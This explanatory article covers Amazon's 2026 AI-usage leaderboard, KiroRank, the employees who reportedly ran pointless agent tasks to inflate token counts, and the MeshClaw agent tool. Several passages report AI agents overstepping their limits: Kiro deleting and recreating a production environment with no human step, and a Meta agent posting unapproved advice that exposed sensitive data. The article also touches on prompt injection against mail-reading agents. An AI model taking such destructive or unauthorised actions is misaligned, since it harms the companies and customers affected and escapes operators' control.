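# Amazon's AI-usage leaderboard and the pointless tasks employees ran to climb it (2026)

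## What was reported in May 2026

In the spring of 2026, some Amazon employees used AI for tasks nobody needed done. Amazon was tracking its staff's AI use, and these tasks raised the figures. The Financial Times reported the practice on May 12. By the end of the month, Amazon had shut KiroRank, an internal page that ranked employees by their AI use. In October, it published guidance for its software engineers that called such usage figures "deeply flawed" but continued to use them.

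Nearly everything known about the gaming of the leaderboard comes from Amazon employees whom reporters did not name. Amazon has confirmed some related facts, such as the leaderboard's existence, but has not said who inflated their numbers or by how much. The reliability of these claims therefore depends heavily on who made them and whether they were describing their own conduct or someone else's.

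### Tokens, agents and Kiro

Amazon counted tokens, the units of text that an AI model reads or writes. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, as Business Standard explains in *Beyond tokenmaxxing*. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, puts the average at about four characters, according to Infobae's *Amazon le pidió a sus ingenieros que dejen de usar tanta IA* (2026), so a page of 3,000 characters is about 750 tokens. The count includes the request, any attached documents, relevant earlier conversation and the model's reply. A short question may take a few dozen tokens, and a coding task may take thousands.

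AI suppliers also commonly charge by the token, so the count is a rough measure of spending. Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* gives the price of Ergo, a model Amazon released in December 2026, as $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. A typed question and its answer use so few tokens that they cost a fraction of a cent at that rate, and it would take a very long time to climb a token ranking by typing questions into a chatbot.

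AI agents remove that limit. An agent is software in which a model takes a series of actions on a user's behalf, such as editing code or sending messages. A chatbot waits for a new question after each answer, but an agent can issue hundreds of its own instructions during one task, Goldstuck writes, and may call the model again to try another approach if its first attempt fails. Each call uses tokens. At Writer, an AI company that also ranks its staff by token use, one employee used almost 11 billion tokens in March 2026, at a cost of more than $50,000, according to Infobae. At four characters per token, that is about 44 billion characters, far more than anyone could type or read in a month. A token total measures only how much text passed through a model, not whether the work was useful.

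"Tokenmaxxing" is slang for using as many tokens as possible, but writers disagree about who does it. In *What is tokenmaxxing?*, an IBM explainer, Bergmann (2026) applies the word to employers who push their staff to maximize token use, and says the trend peaked in spring 2026. Business Standard applies it to staff who run up tokens to look like heavy users of AI. Amazon employees mostly described tokenmaxxing by staff. Much of the later disagreement between Amazon and its critics was about whether the company also encouraged it by setting targets and letting rankings circulate.

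Kiro is Amazon's AI coding tool, which writes software from instructions in plain English. Amazon released it in July 2025, sells it to customers and has its own developers use it. In November 2025, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows*, two senior vice-presidents told engineers in a memo that Kiro was now the company's recommended tool and that Amazon did not plan to support additional coding tools from outside firms. One of them, Dave Treadwell, asked staff six months later not to use AI just for the sake of it.

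### The report of May 12

The Financial Times article *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* opened by stating as fact that Amazon employees were automating non-essential tasks with an internal AI tool to show managers they were using the technology more. The parts of that claim rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

The report's strongest evidence concerns the existence and use of MeshClaw, an in-house program with which employees create agents that connect to their workplace software. Three people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Amazon had begun to deploy it widely in recent weeks. The newspaper cited internal documents showing that more than three dozen people had worked on MeshClaw, and quoted a recent memo promoting its ability to work overnight. Amazon said that thousands of employees were using it every day to automate repetitive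 tasks. As the newspaper described them, the documents concern the product and its makers, and nothing in the report suggests that they mention anyone padding a token count.

The Financial Times based its account of the padding on what employees said about their colleagues. Some employees said that colleagues were using MeshClaw to generate additional, unnecessary AI activity and so raise their token consumption. One said, "Some people are just using MeshClaw to maximise their token usage." No employee in the report admitted to doing this themselves. Employees can be right about what a colleague's agent was doing and still be wrong about the reason. Amazon's statement described MeshClaw as an example of how it let teams experiment with AI, and a clumsy experiment may look a lot like padding to a colleague. Still, it seems less likely that several people independently invented the same motive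 than that the motive was real, at least in some cases. The newspaper did not say how independent they were of one another.

The employees attributed the behavior to pressure. Amazon had set a target for more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI each week, and earlier in the year it had begun tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards. It had told employees that the token statistics would not affect their performance evaluations, but several did not trust this. "Managers are looking at it," one current employee said, adding that some people were very competitive about the figures. But a person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the company discouraged managers from measuring performance by token use.

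These accounts can all be true at once. A company may discourage a practice that some of its managers continue, and an employee who suspects that the boss is watching has much the same reason to run up tokens as one who knows it. The report does not establish that any manager rewarded or punished anyone over a token count.

Amazon had been posting team-wide statistics on AI use, but had recently limited access so that only the employees themselves and managers could see their figures. That fits the newspaper's opening claim about impressing managers better than the line under the headline about climbing the company's leaderboard, since colleagues could no longer see those statistics. Other rankings may have stayed open. Going by the published dates, KiroRank had not yet closed, but the Financial Times named neither KiroRank nor Kiro on May 12, and it is unclear whether KiroRank was among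 the leaderboards its sources had in mind.

In its quoted reply, Amazon discussed the tool but neither confirmed nor denied that staff were inflating their usage. Besides the remark about thousands of employees, the company said it was committed to developing and deploying generative AI safely, securely and responsibly. This may have been a response to a separate complaint in the report, from employees who worried about the security of an agent with permission to act on their behalf. Fortune, the American business magazine, asked Amazon about the story the same day and received no immediate response, according to Roytburg (2026) in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*.

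The Financial Times also did not say how many employees gamed the leaderboard, how many tokens they used or what those tokens cost Amazon. The one large sum in the article, the $200 billion that Amazon was expected to invest in 2026, is mostly for data centers and other AI infrastructure and does not show how much money the pointless tasks wasted. The newspaper said MeshClaw could sort email and start the release of new code, but it did not describe any pointless task that employees gave it. Everything in the article could be true whether the gaming involved a few dozen competitive engineers or was a habit across the whole company.

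Other outlets dropped some of this caution when they repeated the story. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon employees admit to using AI unnecessarily* presented what employees had said about their colleagues as admissions, and Bergmann also wrote that Amazon staff had "admitted" to inflating their numbers. Futurism wrote that employees ran "personal tasks" and had individual usage targets, but the Financial Times article mentions neither. Roytburg included Amazon's staff among employees who were tokenmaxxing at their bosses' request, although the Financial Times had reported only a target for using AI and a general sense of pressure, not a request to burn tokens.

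After Amazon closed its ranking, several employees spoke to 404 Media, a technology news site, and some admitted that they had deliberately cheated to climb it. One said they did so after management told them they were not using AI enough. These first-hand accounts are better evidence that employees gamed the counts than anything in the earlier May 12 report, but they still don't show how widespread the gaming was.

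### From the first tracking to the October memo

The main dates run as follows.

- Early 2026: Amazon began to track token consumption on internal leaderboards. The Financial Times gave no month, but the tracking of AI use in some form was at least two months old by the time of its report. On March 11 The Guardian published complaints from Amazon workers that the company was tracking their use of AI while introducing it haphazardly. The Guardian withheld their names because they feared for their careers. An Amazon spokesperson, Montana MacLachlan, answered that the vast majority of teams said they got a lot of value from the tools.

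- May 12: The Financial Times reported that employees were using MeshClaw for unnecessary tasks.

- May 28: The Financial Times reported that Amazon had shut KiroRank after workers tried to raise their scores with needless tasks. The date comes from ScienceToStartup's *Amazon has shut down an internal leaderboard* (2026), a news listing. As with the first report, the newspaper cited insiders, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. This time, however, Amazon confirmed the central fact: a spokesperson told the news site Business Insider that the company had "deprecated" the ranking, meaning withdrawn it from use, as Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI* relates. Some later coverage has the date wrong. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, describes KiroRank as scoring staff in June, when it was already gone.

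- September: Amazon circulated a memo among its engineers that redefined the job of a software developer and discussed how far to trust counts of AI use.

- October 27: Amazon posted the memo on its public website, with an introduction by Terk Terkowitz, a vice-president and senior engineer in its stores division. Many readers therefore met it as a new response to the trouble in May, though Amazon's engineers had seen it the month before, as The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs* makes clear.

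## The target for developers to use AI every week

The target was public months before the trouble in May. In February 2026, the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* cited employees who said Amazon wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding every week and closely tracked how many did. In May the newspaper gave the figure as more than 80 percent and did not mention coding. In the Guardian article *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (Bansal, March 11, 2026), a software engineer said some managers aimed to get at least 80 percent of their own team using AI tools weekly.

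These targets differ slightly. Asking a chatbot to summarize an email would count under the May wording but not under February's. A company-wide target, unlike a team target, could also be met even if a few teams never used AI. All three versions come from employees, and Amazon's quoted replies to the Guardian and, in May, to the Financial Times do not confirm the number. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* nonetheless repeated it as an established company goal. Employees gave much the same figure on three occasions, so Amazon probably set a target close to it.

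### Kiro and the outside tools

None of these versions required developers to use Amazon's own AI, but Amazon was steering its engineers towards its own tool, Kiro. A November 2025 memo, which Amazon confirmed to Reuters, recommended Kiro but left existing tools in place. The month before, Amazon had marked OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, "Do Not Use" after assessing it for about six months. Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code, briefly had the same label until a reporter asked about it. Engineers needed formal approval to use an outside tool on production code, the code that runs live products, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*.

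Amazon wanted faster coding, but it also had a commercial interest in engineers using its tools. In the memo, Amazon told engineers that it used their feedback to improve those tools, so an engineer working in Kiro was also testing a product that Amazon sells.

Many of the engineers who objected wanted more AI, or at least better AI. Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code* reports that about 1,500 employees in one internal forum thread supported making Claude Code an officially approved tool. Some found it awkward to sell Claude Code to customers through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, when they could not use it themselves. Amazon gave way in May 2026 and made both outside tools available, according to Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*. The company also said that 83 percent of its engineers were using Kiro, up from the roughly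 70 percent it had claimed earlier in the year.

Tangermann does not say what period the 83 percent figure covers. If it counts weekly users, Amazon had passed its target on Kiro alone by the month the Financial Times reported the padding. But a count of everyone who opened Kiro once in a quarter would be much higher than a weekly count.

### Clarity and the dashboards

Two people with knowledge of the tracking told the technology news site The Information that Amazon tracked AI use with an internal system called Clarity, which also records office attendance. Clarity holds figures on each team's overall AI use and shows at least some managers which tools people are using, including Kiro, according to the site's article *Amazon Tracking Employee Usage of AI*.

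The article counts Amazon among companies that make AI use a factor in pay and promotions, but its evidence about Amazon covers only promotions in one unit, the supply chain optimization technology team, which works on problems such as fast delivery at low cost. In July 2025 the unit's vice-president, Matt Taddy, announced that everyone up for promotion there would face questions about AI. Previously only candidates for posts above L7, a middle-management grade, had faced them. Candidates had to describe how they had used AI to innovate or work more efficiently, with specific examples and measurable outcomes. Those who were already managers also had to say how they had "accomplished more with less", for example by using AI to deliver results without adding staff. A token total would not have answered these questions, and The Information does not mention any assessor looking up a candidate's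 numbers in Clarity.

A supply chain engineer also told Bansal that promotion documents now included a question about how a candidate had used AI. She may well have been describing the same change. If so, the two articles are evidence about only one unit of Amazon.

Bansal describes two dashboards. One let managers see whether their team members used certain tools and how often. The other, which the Guardian viewed, let teams see their own adoption, engagement and "depth of usage". "Every team treats it differently," said an engineer who had worked at Amazon for more than a decade. Another engineer said the principal engineer on her team had told the people under him that he checked it daily. Because scrutiny could vary this much between teams, Amazon's general statements about its policy are weak evidence of what a particular engineer experienced.

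### What the retail division measured

In April 2026, Business Insider described an internal document from Amazon's retail division, Stores, that contains another 80 percent goal. The division wanted 80 percent of its engineering teams to adopt "AI-native" practices, which roughly means using AI throughout software development rather than for occasional tasks. People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates* reports that about 60 percent had done so by February. The division has a little over 2,100 teams, so about 1,260 had adopted the practices, and the goal would be about 1,680. The weekly target counts developers rather than teams, so a division could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

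Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams*, lists other measures the division tracked, including weekly deployments per engineer (how often new code goes live), monthly active users and net promoter scores, which are based on how likely people are to recommend a tool. Another measure, the "Value Deriving Event", counted how often engineers generated output with an AI tool or gave feedback on it. Despite its name, it seems to have counted output whether or not anyone needed it.

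The division also expected most teams to release software three times as fast, and at least 25 teams to increase their output tenfold. Amazon's senior leadership group followed the progress. Wasting tokens would not help a team reach those goals, but the goals made AI hard to refuse. Jacobs's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* reports that engineers told the New York Times in 2025 that AI was technically optional, but that they needed it to meet output goals that affected their performance reviews. Some teams had shrunk by half and still had to deliver as much code.

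The retail division knew that targets can distort behavior. Its document cites Goodhart's law, but also tells managers to "set clear adoption and engagement targets". According to People Matters, engineers had complained about central mandates, unclear measures of success and having to report their own progress. Amazon responded by moving away from strict mandates and replacing the manual reports with automated tracking. This saved engineers some work, but they probably also lost a chance to explain what they had used the AI for.

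The division had also written six "AI-native engineering tenets", which Business Insider's *Read Amazon's 6 internal tenets for AI adoption* (2026) printed in full:

- "Delivery first, cost second": build something that works now and reduce its computing cost later.
- "AI-native is not AI-exclusive": use the best approach to a problem, which will not always be AI.
- "Cutting edge, not bleeding edge": do not chase every new model, and switch only when the benefits outweigh the costs.
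- "With you, not for you": rely on the expertise of existing teams, who must put their own time into any pilot.
- "Not all preferences are requirements": design for hundreds of teams, even if that disappoints a few.
- "No black boxes": keep every solution auditable and understandable, even at some loss of performance.

None of the tenets calls for using more tokens, and an engineer could cite the second as a reason not to use AI for a task. The first could have encouraged heavier use, since a developer who followed it would have little reason to worry about the price of an agent's work. But several of the tenets read as promises from a central group that builds AI tools for other teams, and ordinary developers probably would not have looked to them for guidance on how much AI to use.

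### Layoffs and the fear of falling behind

A weekly usage target is mild in itself, but Amazon's staff received it while the company was cutting jobs and after its chief executive had told them that AI would shrink the workforce.

Andy Jassy sent that message to employees on June 17, 2025. He wrote that Amazon expected efficiency gains from AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" over the next few years, although it would need more people in some kinds of jobs. He urged staff to experiment with AI whenever they could, and said that those who embraced the change would be "well-positioned to have high impact". Nusca (2025), in *Andy Jassy prepares Amazon for an era of AI cost-cutting*, put it more bluntly, writing that AI was coming for employees' jobs and that their best bet was to embrace it.

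Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and about 16,000 more in January 2026, together nearly a tenth of its roughly 350,000 corporate employees. The company said it was removing layers of management and bureaucracy, and its January message does not mention AI. But Beth Galetti, the senior vice-president responsible for staff, explained the October cuts partly by calling the current generation of AI the most transformative technology since the internet, according to CRN's *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Layoffs; Says ‘AI’ Innovation Reason For ‘Reducing Roles’*. Jassy then said that the October cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", as quoted by Angelo (2026) in *Amazon demands proof of productivity from employees, asking for list of accomplishments*.

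Jassy may have been right about the cause of the cuts, but employees could still have seen a link between using AI and keeping their jobs. He had predicted that AI would shrink the workforce, the workforce had then shrunk, and managers could see who was using AI. A software engineer in the retail business, whom Bansal calls Denny, said that people who did not adapt risked becoming obsolete and losing their jobs "in the next layoff". None of these reports shows that Amazon dismissed anyone for using AI too little. One developer who complained to the Guardian about Kiro lost her job a few days later, but the article does not say why.

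Bansal spoke to more than half a dozen current and former corporate employees, in jobs ranging from software engineering to data analysis. Denny said that whenever a task came up, managers mostly wanted to know whether AI could do it faster, which led people to use AI "just for the sake of it". He said a teammate had announced that an AI agent saved him about a week of work on a feature, but when Denny looked at the code review, he found dozens of comments from colleagues pointing out basic problems. A supply chain engineer said AI tools helped her in about one attempt in three, and that checking the results often took longer than doing the task without AI. A former product manager recalled that the questions Amazon asked staff at login had shifted from their careers and teams to whether they used AI daily and considered themselves "power users".

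This testimony predates the Financial Times report about MeshClaw by two months and describes milder behavior. Denny's teammate was building a real feature, though the agent did it badly. Using AI on work that would go better without it is wasteful, but nobody in the Guardian article describes inventing work to raise a usage count. The article does show that the pressure to use AI reached people outside software development.

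### Amazon's position

Amazon spokesperson Montana MacLachlan told Bansal, "We don't mandate teams use AI tools," and said the company did not instruct managers to consider AI use when evaluating staff. In May, Amazon said it tracked tokens to understand cost and efficiency and did not encourage using them to measure a developer's performance, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Workers Say Pressure Leads to Needless AI Use* (2026). Amazon also preferred the word "dashboards" to "leaderboards".

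An 80 percent target is compatible with having no mandate, since it leaves one developer in five free to abstain. The claim that teams chose their own tools is harder to accept for the months before May 2026, when Codex was off limits and production work with Claude Code needed approval. Amazon said it did not instruct managers to consider AI use in evaluations, but this left them free to do so, and one employee has described being criticized in a review for using AI too little. The promotion questions in the supply chain unit also fit poorly with the company's position, unless Amazon regards promotions as separate from evaluations. However, Angelo writes that the company-wide review, which helps determine pay, asks employees for three to five accomplishments, and an employee could not sensibly list a token total as one of them.

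### How little the target required

The weekly target is an adoption rate, which is the number of developers who used AI at least once that week divided by the total number of developers. If 81 developers in a group of 100 each send one prompt on Monday and don't use AI again that week, the rate is 81 percent and the group meets the target. If 80 developers run agents all day and the other 20 never use AI, the group uses far more tokens but misses the target, because its rate is 80 percent and the target is "more than 80".

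After a developer's first prompt in a week, further prompts don't raise the rate. If a prompt and its answer take 500 tokens, the 81 developers can meet the target with a total of 40,500 tokens. The employee at Writer who averaged around 350 million tokens a day in March would count as one person in an adoption rate.

The target could still put pressure on individuals, particularly in small teams. In a team of five, "more than 80 percent" means all five, so a manager who took the target seriously would have good reason to press the last engineer not using AI. That engineer could comply by asking Kiro one question a week. Amazon remains interested in low adoption. Its October memo recommends watching the tenth percentile of AI adoption to find teams that are not embracing the tools, according to Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*.

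The weekly target explains why a reluctant developer would open an AI tool, but not why anyone would leave an agent running on pointless work. Some employees may have done more than the target required because they did not know exactly what Amazon was counting, but the likelier reason is the individual token counts, which managers could see. The employees who spoke to the Financial Times blamed both the target and the token tracking, but only a token count keeps rising with every further task. Amazon is not reported to have said how many tokens were enough, so employees who worried about their count, or wanted to beat a colleague's, had no obvious point at which to stop.

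## MeshClaw, the agent tool used to raise token counts

MeshClaw's agents could start code releases, sort email and act in Slack, a workplace messaging app, with nobody watching. An employee's token count could therefore rise while the employee was in a meeting or asleep. This made MeshClaw convenient for inflating token counts, but its inventors had also wanted it to work unattended.

### From OpenClaw to MeshClaw

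MeshClaw began as a side project of three Amazon engineers, Bolin Chen, Zejiang Guo and Zezhen Xu, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026). They wanted to give an agent a task, walk away and come back to something worth reviewing. They also wanted to run several tasks at once.

A similar tool, OpenClaw, already existed outside Amazon. This free, open-source program drew wide attention in February 2026. It runs agents on the user's own computer. Its gateway runs in the background and connects the agent to the user's chat apps, so a WhatsApp voice note and a Slack text reach the same agent, as freeCodeCamp explains. Other parts let the agent browse the web, open files and keep a long-term memory.

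OpenClaw users choose which AI model their agent uses. Some models run on the same computer as the agent, but Claude and Gemini run in data centers. An agent that uses either of them sends text to an outside supplier at every step, even if the agent itself runs on the user's machine, and the supplier counts the tokens.

An OpenClaw agent can also start work without a message from anyone. *OpenClaw Architecture*, a technical guide, gives the example of an assistant that makes a phone call at 3 a.m. A timer creates an event, the gateway puts it in a queue, the agent takes a turn, and one of its tools places the call.

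Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) describes OpenClaw's guardrails as minimal and lists the companies, including Nvidia, Anthropic and Perplexity, that rushed to release similar tools that businesses would accept. MeshClaw was Amazon's version for its own staff. Its makers write on Kiro's blog that they needed a tool that met the company's security requirements for internal development and built it on top of Kiro.

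About three dozen employees had worked on MeshClaw by May. On August 4, Amazon released it to the public as Kiro Crew (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Amazon said that by then nearly 500 people had contributed to it and more than 39,000 of the company's "builders" had adopted it, all in less than six months. The announcement does not mention the padding of token counts, but The Stack's *Amazon open sources its enterprise safe OpenClaw-alike* does.

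Muhammad Ishaq, chief technology officer of Nextbridge, took those numbers as proof that people were solving real problems with the tool, since they had adopted it without a mandate. But Amazon had a weekly target for AI use and was tracking tokens for at least part of that period, and the 39,000 would also include employees who opened MeshClaw only to please a manager. The number of contributors is better evidence that people found the tool useful, because few people would work on improving a tool they didn't need.

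The memo that the Financial Times quoted in May said that MeshClaw "dreams overnight to consolidate what it learned". This presumably meant that the program reviewed its records while the user was away. If it used a model to do so, it was using tokens without anyone giving it a task.

Kiro's release notes list more of what the public version could do in August, though Amazon may have added some of these features after May. An agent could work for ten hours or more and save its progress so that it did not have to start over after a crash. It could also repeat a job on a schedule or split one among several agents working in parallel.

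The schedule was probably the most useful feature for someone who wanted a higher token count, since a job needs to be set up only once. Kiro's product page, *Keep work moving*, includes a sample program that checks on software releases every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. It also advertises agents that search a team's backlog for old problems and missing tests and start on them "without waiting to be asked". If MeshClaw's agents did this too, some of the needless activity that employees noticed may have been work that agents found on their own, without anyone intending to run up tokens.

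Kiro Crew can run jobs that need no reasoning as ordinary scripts, which use no tokens because they don't call a model. An engineer trying to climb a ranking would have a reason to give those jobs to an agent instead, even though scripts would cost less.

### Why an agent uses more tokens than a chat

An AI model does not remember one request when it receives the next. The program around it has to supply the earlier material again each time, and an agent makes many requests in the course of one task:

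1. The program sends the model the user's task, along with standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The model replies with an action, such as a command to open a log file.
3. The program carries out the action and adds the command and its result to the record.
4. The program sends the whole record back to the model, which replies with the next action.

The last three steps repeat until the model replies with a finished answer or the program reaches some limit.

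The record is long from the start. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a guide to Claude Code, simulates a session that opens with 4,200 tokens of instructions the user never sees. Every command and its result then take up more space, according to OpenClaw's documentation. A command of a few words can return thousands of lines.

These figures are illustrative, not measurements of an Amazon task. Suppose an agent starts with a record of 20,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, counting the model's reply and the result of the action. The first request contains 20,000 input tokens, the second 22,000, the third 24,000 and so on.

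| Step | Input tokens in this request | Input tokens so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 22,000 | 42,000 |
| 10 | 38,000 | 290,000 |
| 25 | 68,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 50 | 118,000 | 3,450,000 |

An agent that starts with S tokens, adds d tokens per step and takes n steps sends a total of nS + dn(n − 1)/2 tokens. In this case, that is 1,000,000 tokens for sending the starting material 50 times and 2,450,000 for repeatedly sending the additions. The last request includes everything the agent had sent before but contains only 118,000 tokens, so about 97 percent of the total is text the model had already received.

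This one agent task uses as much input as 3,450 separate questions of 1,000 tokens each.

The comparison assumes that the questions are asked separately. Chat programs also resend earlier messages, so if someone asked all hundred questions in one conversation, with each exchange adding 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 5 million, more than the agent used. But a person would have to type a hundred questions to reach that total, whereas the agent needs one instruction and can go through its 50 steps while the employee does something else.

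Longer tasks use disproportionately more tokens. A 90-step task uses 9.81 million in total, almost three times as many as a 50-step task. The record can't keep growing, because a model accepts only a limited amount of text at once. The limit in Anthropic's simulation is 200,000 tokens, which the agent in the example would reach at step 91. Before then, the program has to shorten the record, usually by replacing the older parts with a summary.

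The Writer employee's monthly total of almost 11 billion tokens, one of the largest reported, equals about 3,200 tasks like the one in the example, or roughly 100 a day. One person could hardly supervise that many, but scheduled agents working in parallel could complete them.

Much of this repetition is billed at a reduced rate, because many suppliers store the work a model has done on the opening part of a request and charge less when the next request begins with the same text. This technique, called prompt caching, does not necessarily remove the repeated tokens from the count. A leaderboard that included cached text would credit the agent in the example with all 3.45 million input tokens, while one that excluded it might credit the agent with little more than 118,000. The Financial Times did not report whether Amazon's leaderboards counted cached text. If they did, a high token count need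 not have meant an equally high bill.

According to InfoQ, some users of the public version, Kiro Crew, report that it uses tokens significantly faster than Kiro's ordinary command-line tool. InfoQ gives no figures.

### Acting with the user's permissions

One of the employees uneasy about MeshClaw's security told the Financial Times, "The default security posture terrifies me," and said they were not about to let it "go off and just do its own thing". The newspaper did not report which default settings alarmed the employee.

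An agent working with an engineer's permissions can do whatever the engineer can, which may include releasing code to customers or deleting a database. Its mistakes can take effect before anyone has read them, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until someone acts on it. An agent that sorts email is also at risk because outsiders can send it messages written to look like instructions. James Everingham, who runs Guild.ai, told Axios that agents will use all the access they have to reach a goal, "whether it's right or wrong". His company sells help with managing agents, so he has an interest in the warning, but the advice Axios drew from him and others is only to keep using agents while limiting the tools and data they can reach.

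Running needless tasks probably adds to the risk, because each one is another chance for an agent to make a mistake, and an employee who does not need the result has little reason to check it. None of the reports describes damage from a task that someone ran only to raise their token count.

In March 2026, an in-house Meta agent similar to OpenClaw posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval, Meta confirmed to Axios. Another employee followed the advice, which gave staff access to sensitive company and customer information. Meta said there was no evidence that any of them had looked at it.

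### The disputed outages

Amazon's experience with Kiro gave employees another reason to be wary. In mid-December 2025, one system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, was interrupted for 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and the tool's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, according to GeekWire.

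Amazon published a rebuttal in February 2026, the day after the newspaper's report. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions under which a person or program works). It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. A spokesperson told Reuters reporters Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh that the region was in mainland China. Amazon also said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

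The two accounts disagree mainly about what to blame. Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, but says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A person with the wrong permissions could have done equal damage, but the MeshClaw employees were worried about exactly this combination of an agent and permissions that nobody had set carefully enough, so Amazon's explanation does little to reassure them. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

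That employee referred to more than one outage because the newspaper had reported two. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was disputing where it happened. GeekWire does not report that Amazon denied AI tools were involved.

Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours in early March 2026, and customers could not complete purchases or check prices. Amazon attributed the outage to an erroneous software deployment. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that it was one of four high-severity incidents in a single week.

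The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note for a meeting about the site's recent problems. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. It also named new uses of generative AI with safeguards "not yet fully established" as a contributing factor. Roytburg writes that someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting and that the Financial Times had seen both versions. The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment.

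Amazon replied that only one of the incidents reviewed at the meeting had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" because, it said, its systems should have contained the engineer's mistake. This is hard to accept in full, since the mistake was following the AI tool's advice. But Amazon did not say which incident this was, and the briefing note did not list the incidents to be discussed, so there is no good evidence that AI brought down the site for six hours.

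Job cuts were another possible explanation for Amazon's technical troubles. Several engineers had told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to handle each day. Amazon disputed that the cuts had increased outages.

The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes, citing the briefing note by senior vice-president Dave Treadwell. Amazon said it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Roytburg writes that Treadwell made a vaguer promise, in internal documents obtained by the broadcaster CNBC, of "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

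None of these reports links an outage to MeshClaw, and the December outage almost certainly happened before MeshClaw existed. According to the newspaper, an agent made a destructive change by itself in December, and a person might have refused the change if asked to approve it. In the March case that Amazon described, however, the AI tool could affect the system only through a person, who trusted the tool.

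### Safeguards in the public version

Kiro Crew's documentation gives some idea of how Amazon has tried to limit these agents, although Kiro Crew's settings may differ from those MeshClaw had in May. The first public release blocked 137 patterns of dangerous commands. It also had a sandbox, which keeps an agent's programs away from parts of the computer, but it was off by default. The blog post announcing the release listed the sandbox among protections present "from day one" and did not mention that users had to turn it on.

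By October the sandbox was on by default, according to Kiro's user guide *Security*. In its default mode, the sandbox still lets programs that the agent starts access the files holding an engineer's AWS credentials and remote login keys, so that ordinary work with those services can continue. Other rules stop the agent from opening these files directly. The list of forbidden commands includes several that shut down cloud servers or tear down whole environments. A rule like that might have prevented the December deletion, depending on the command Kiro used.

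By default, MeshClaw also doesn't ask the user before taking an action that passes the automatic checks. Engineers can require approval for each action instead, but then an agent working at midnight may have to wait until morning. Engineers used MeshClaw largely because it could work unattended, so requiring approval would best address employees' fears but would also remove much of the tool's value.

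At its re:Invent conference in 2026, AWS announced a version for whole teams, Shared Kiro Crew. Each shared crew has its own identity and budget, according to CIOL's *AWS Reinvents Software Engineering With Shared AI Workspaces and Advanced Bug Detection*. The separate identity in principle lets a company give an agent fewer permissions than the engineers who use it, and tell its actions apart from theirs. The budget lets engineering managers see what the crew consumes. An employee would probably find it harder to present a shared crew's token use as evidence of their own enthusiasm for AI.

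## KiroRank, the employee ranking Amazon shut down

KiroRank ranked individual Amazon employees by their activity on Kiro. Heavy AI users could also earn an accompanying badge that appeared beside their name in the company directory. Amazon shut KiroRank down in the last week of May 2026, and the company, one of its senior vice-presidents and its employees gave different reasons for the shutdown.

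### How the ranking worked

Amazon said in a statement quoted in Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* (2026) that a group of employees had "recently" built KiroRank to show colleagues how AI could speed up their work. The published statement does not name the employees or give a launch date, so it is unclear whether KiroRank ran for weeks or months.

The reports describe KiroRank's scoring only loosely, and none gives a formula. The Financial Times wrote that it scored Kiro's users "based on their AI activity", in a passage quoted by Telecom Live's *Amazon reportedly shuts down 'employee AI leadership board'*. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) says it tracked several AI tools, including Kiro. Mint says it tracked tokens. Tokens probably affected the score, because the senior vice-president who discussed the ranking with staff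 complained that workers had padded their token consumption.

The best way to cheat would have depended on KiroRank's formula. If it added up input tokens, the 50-step agent task described earlier would score as much as thousands of separate questions. If it counted the requests an employee made, the agent task would score 1, and a simple program that sent Kiro one short question after another would beat any agent. Employees reportedly used both methods. The Financial Times described agents carrying out needless actions, and an employee told 404 Media about automated prompts.

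One employee said KiroRank was widely accessible throughout the company, Tech Newsday reports. *We may be flying blind* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon told the business magazine Fortune the ranking was still in beta testing and only some employees used it. Both can be true, since a page that anyone may open can still have few regular visitors. It is also unclear what "used" means here, since KiroRank may have scored people who never looked at it.

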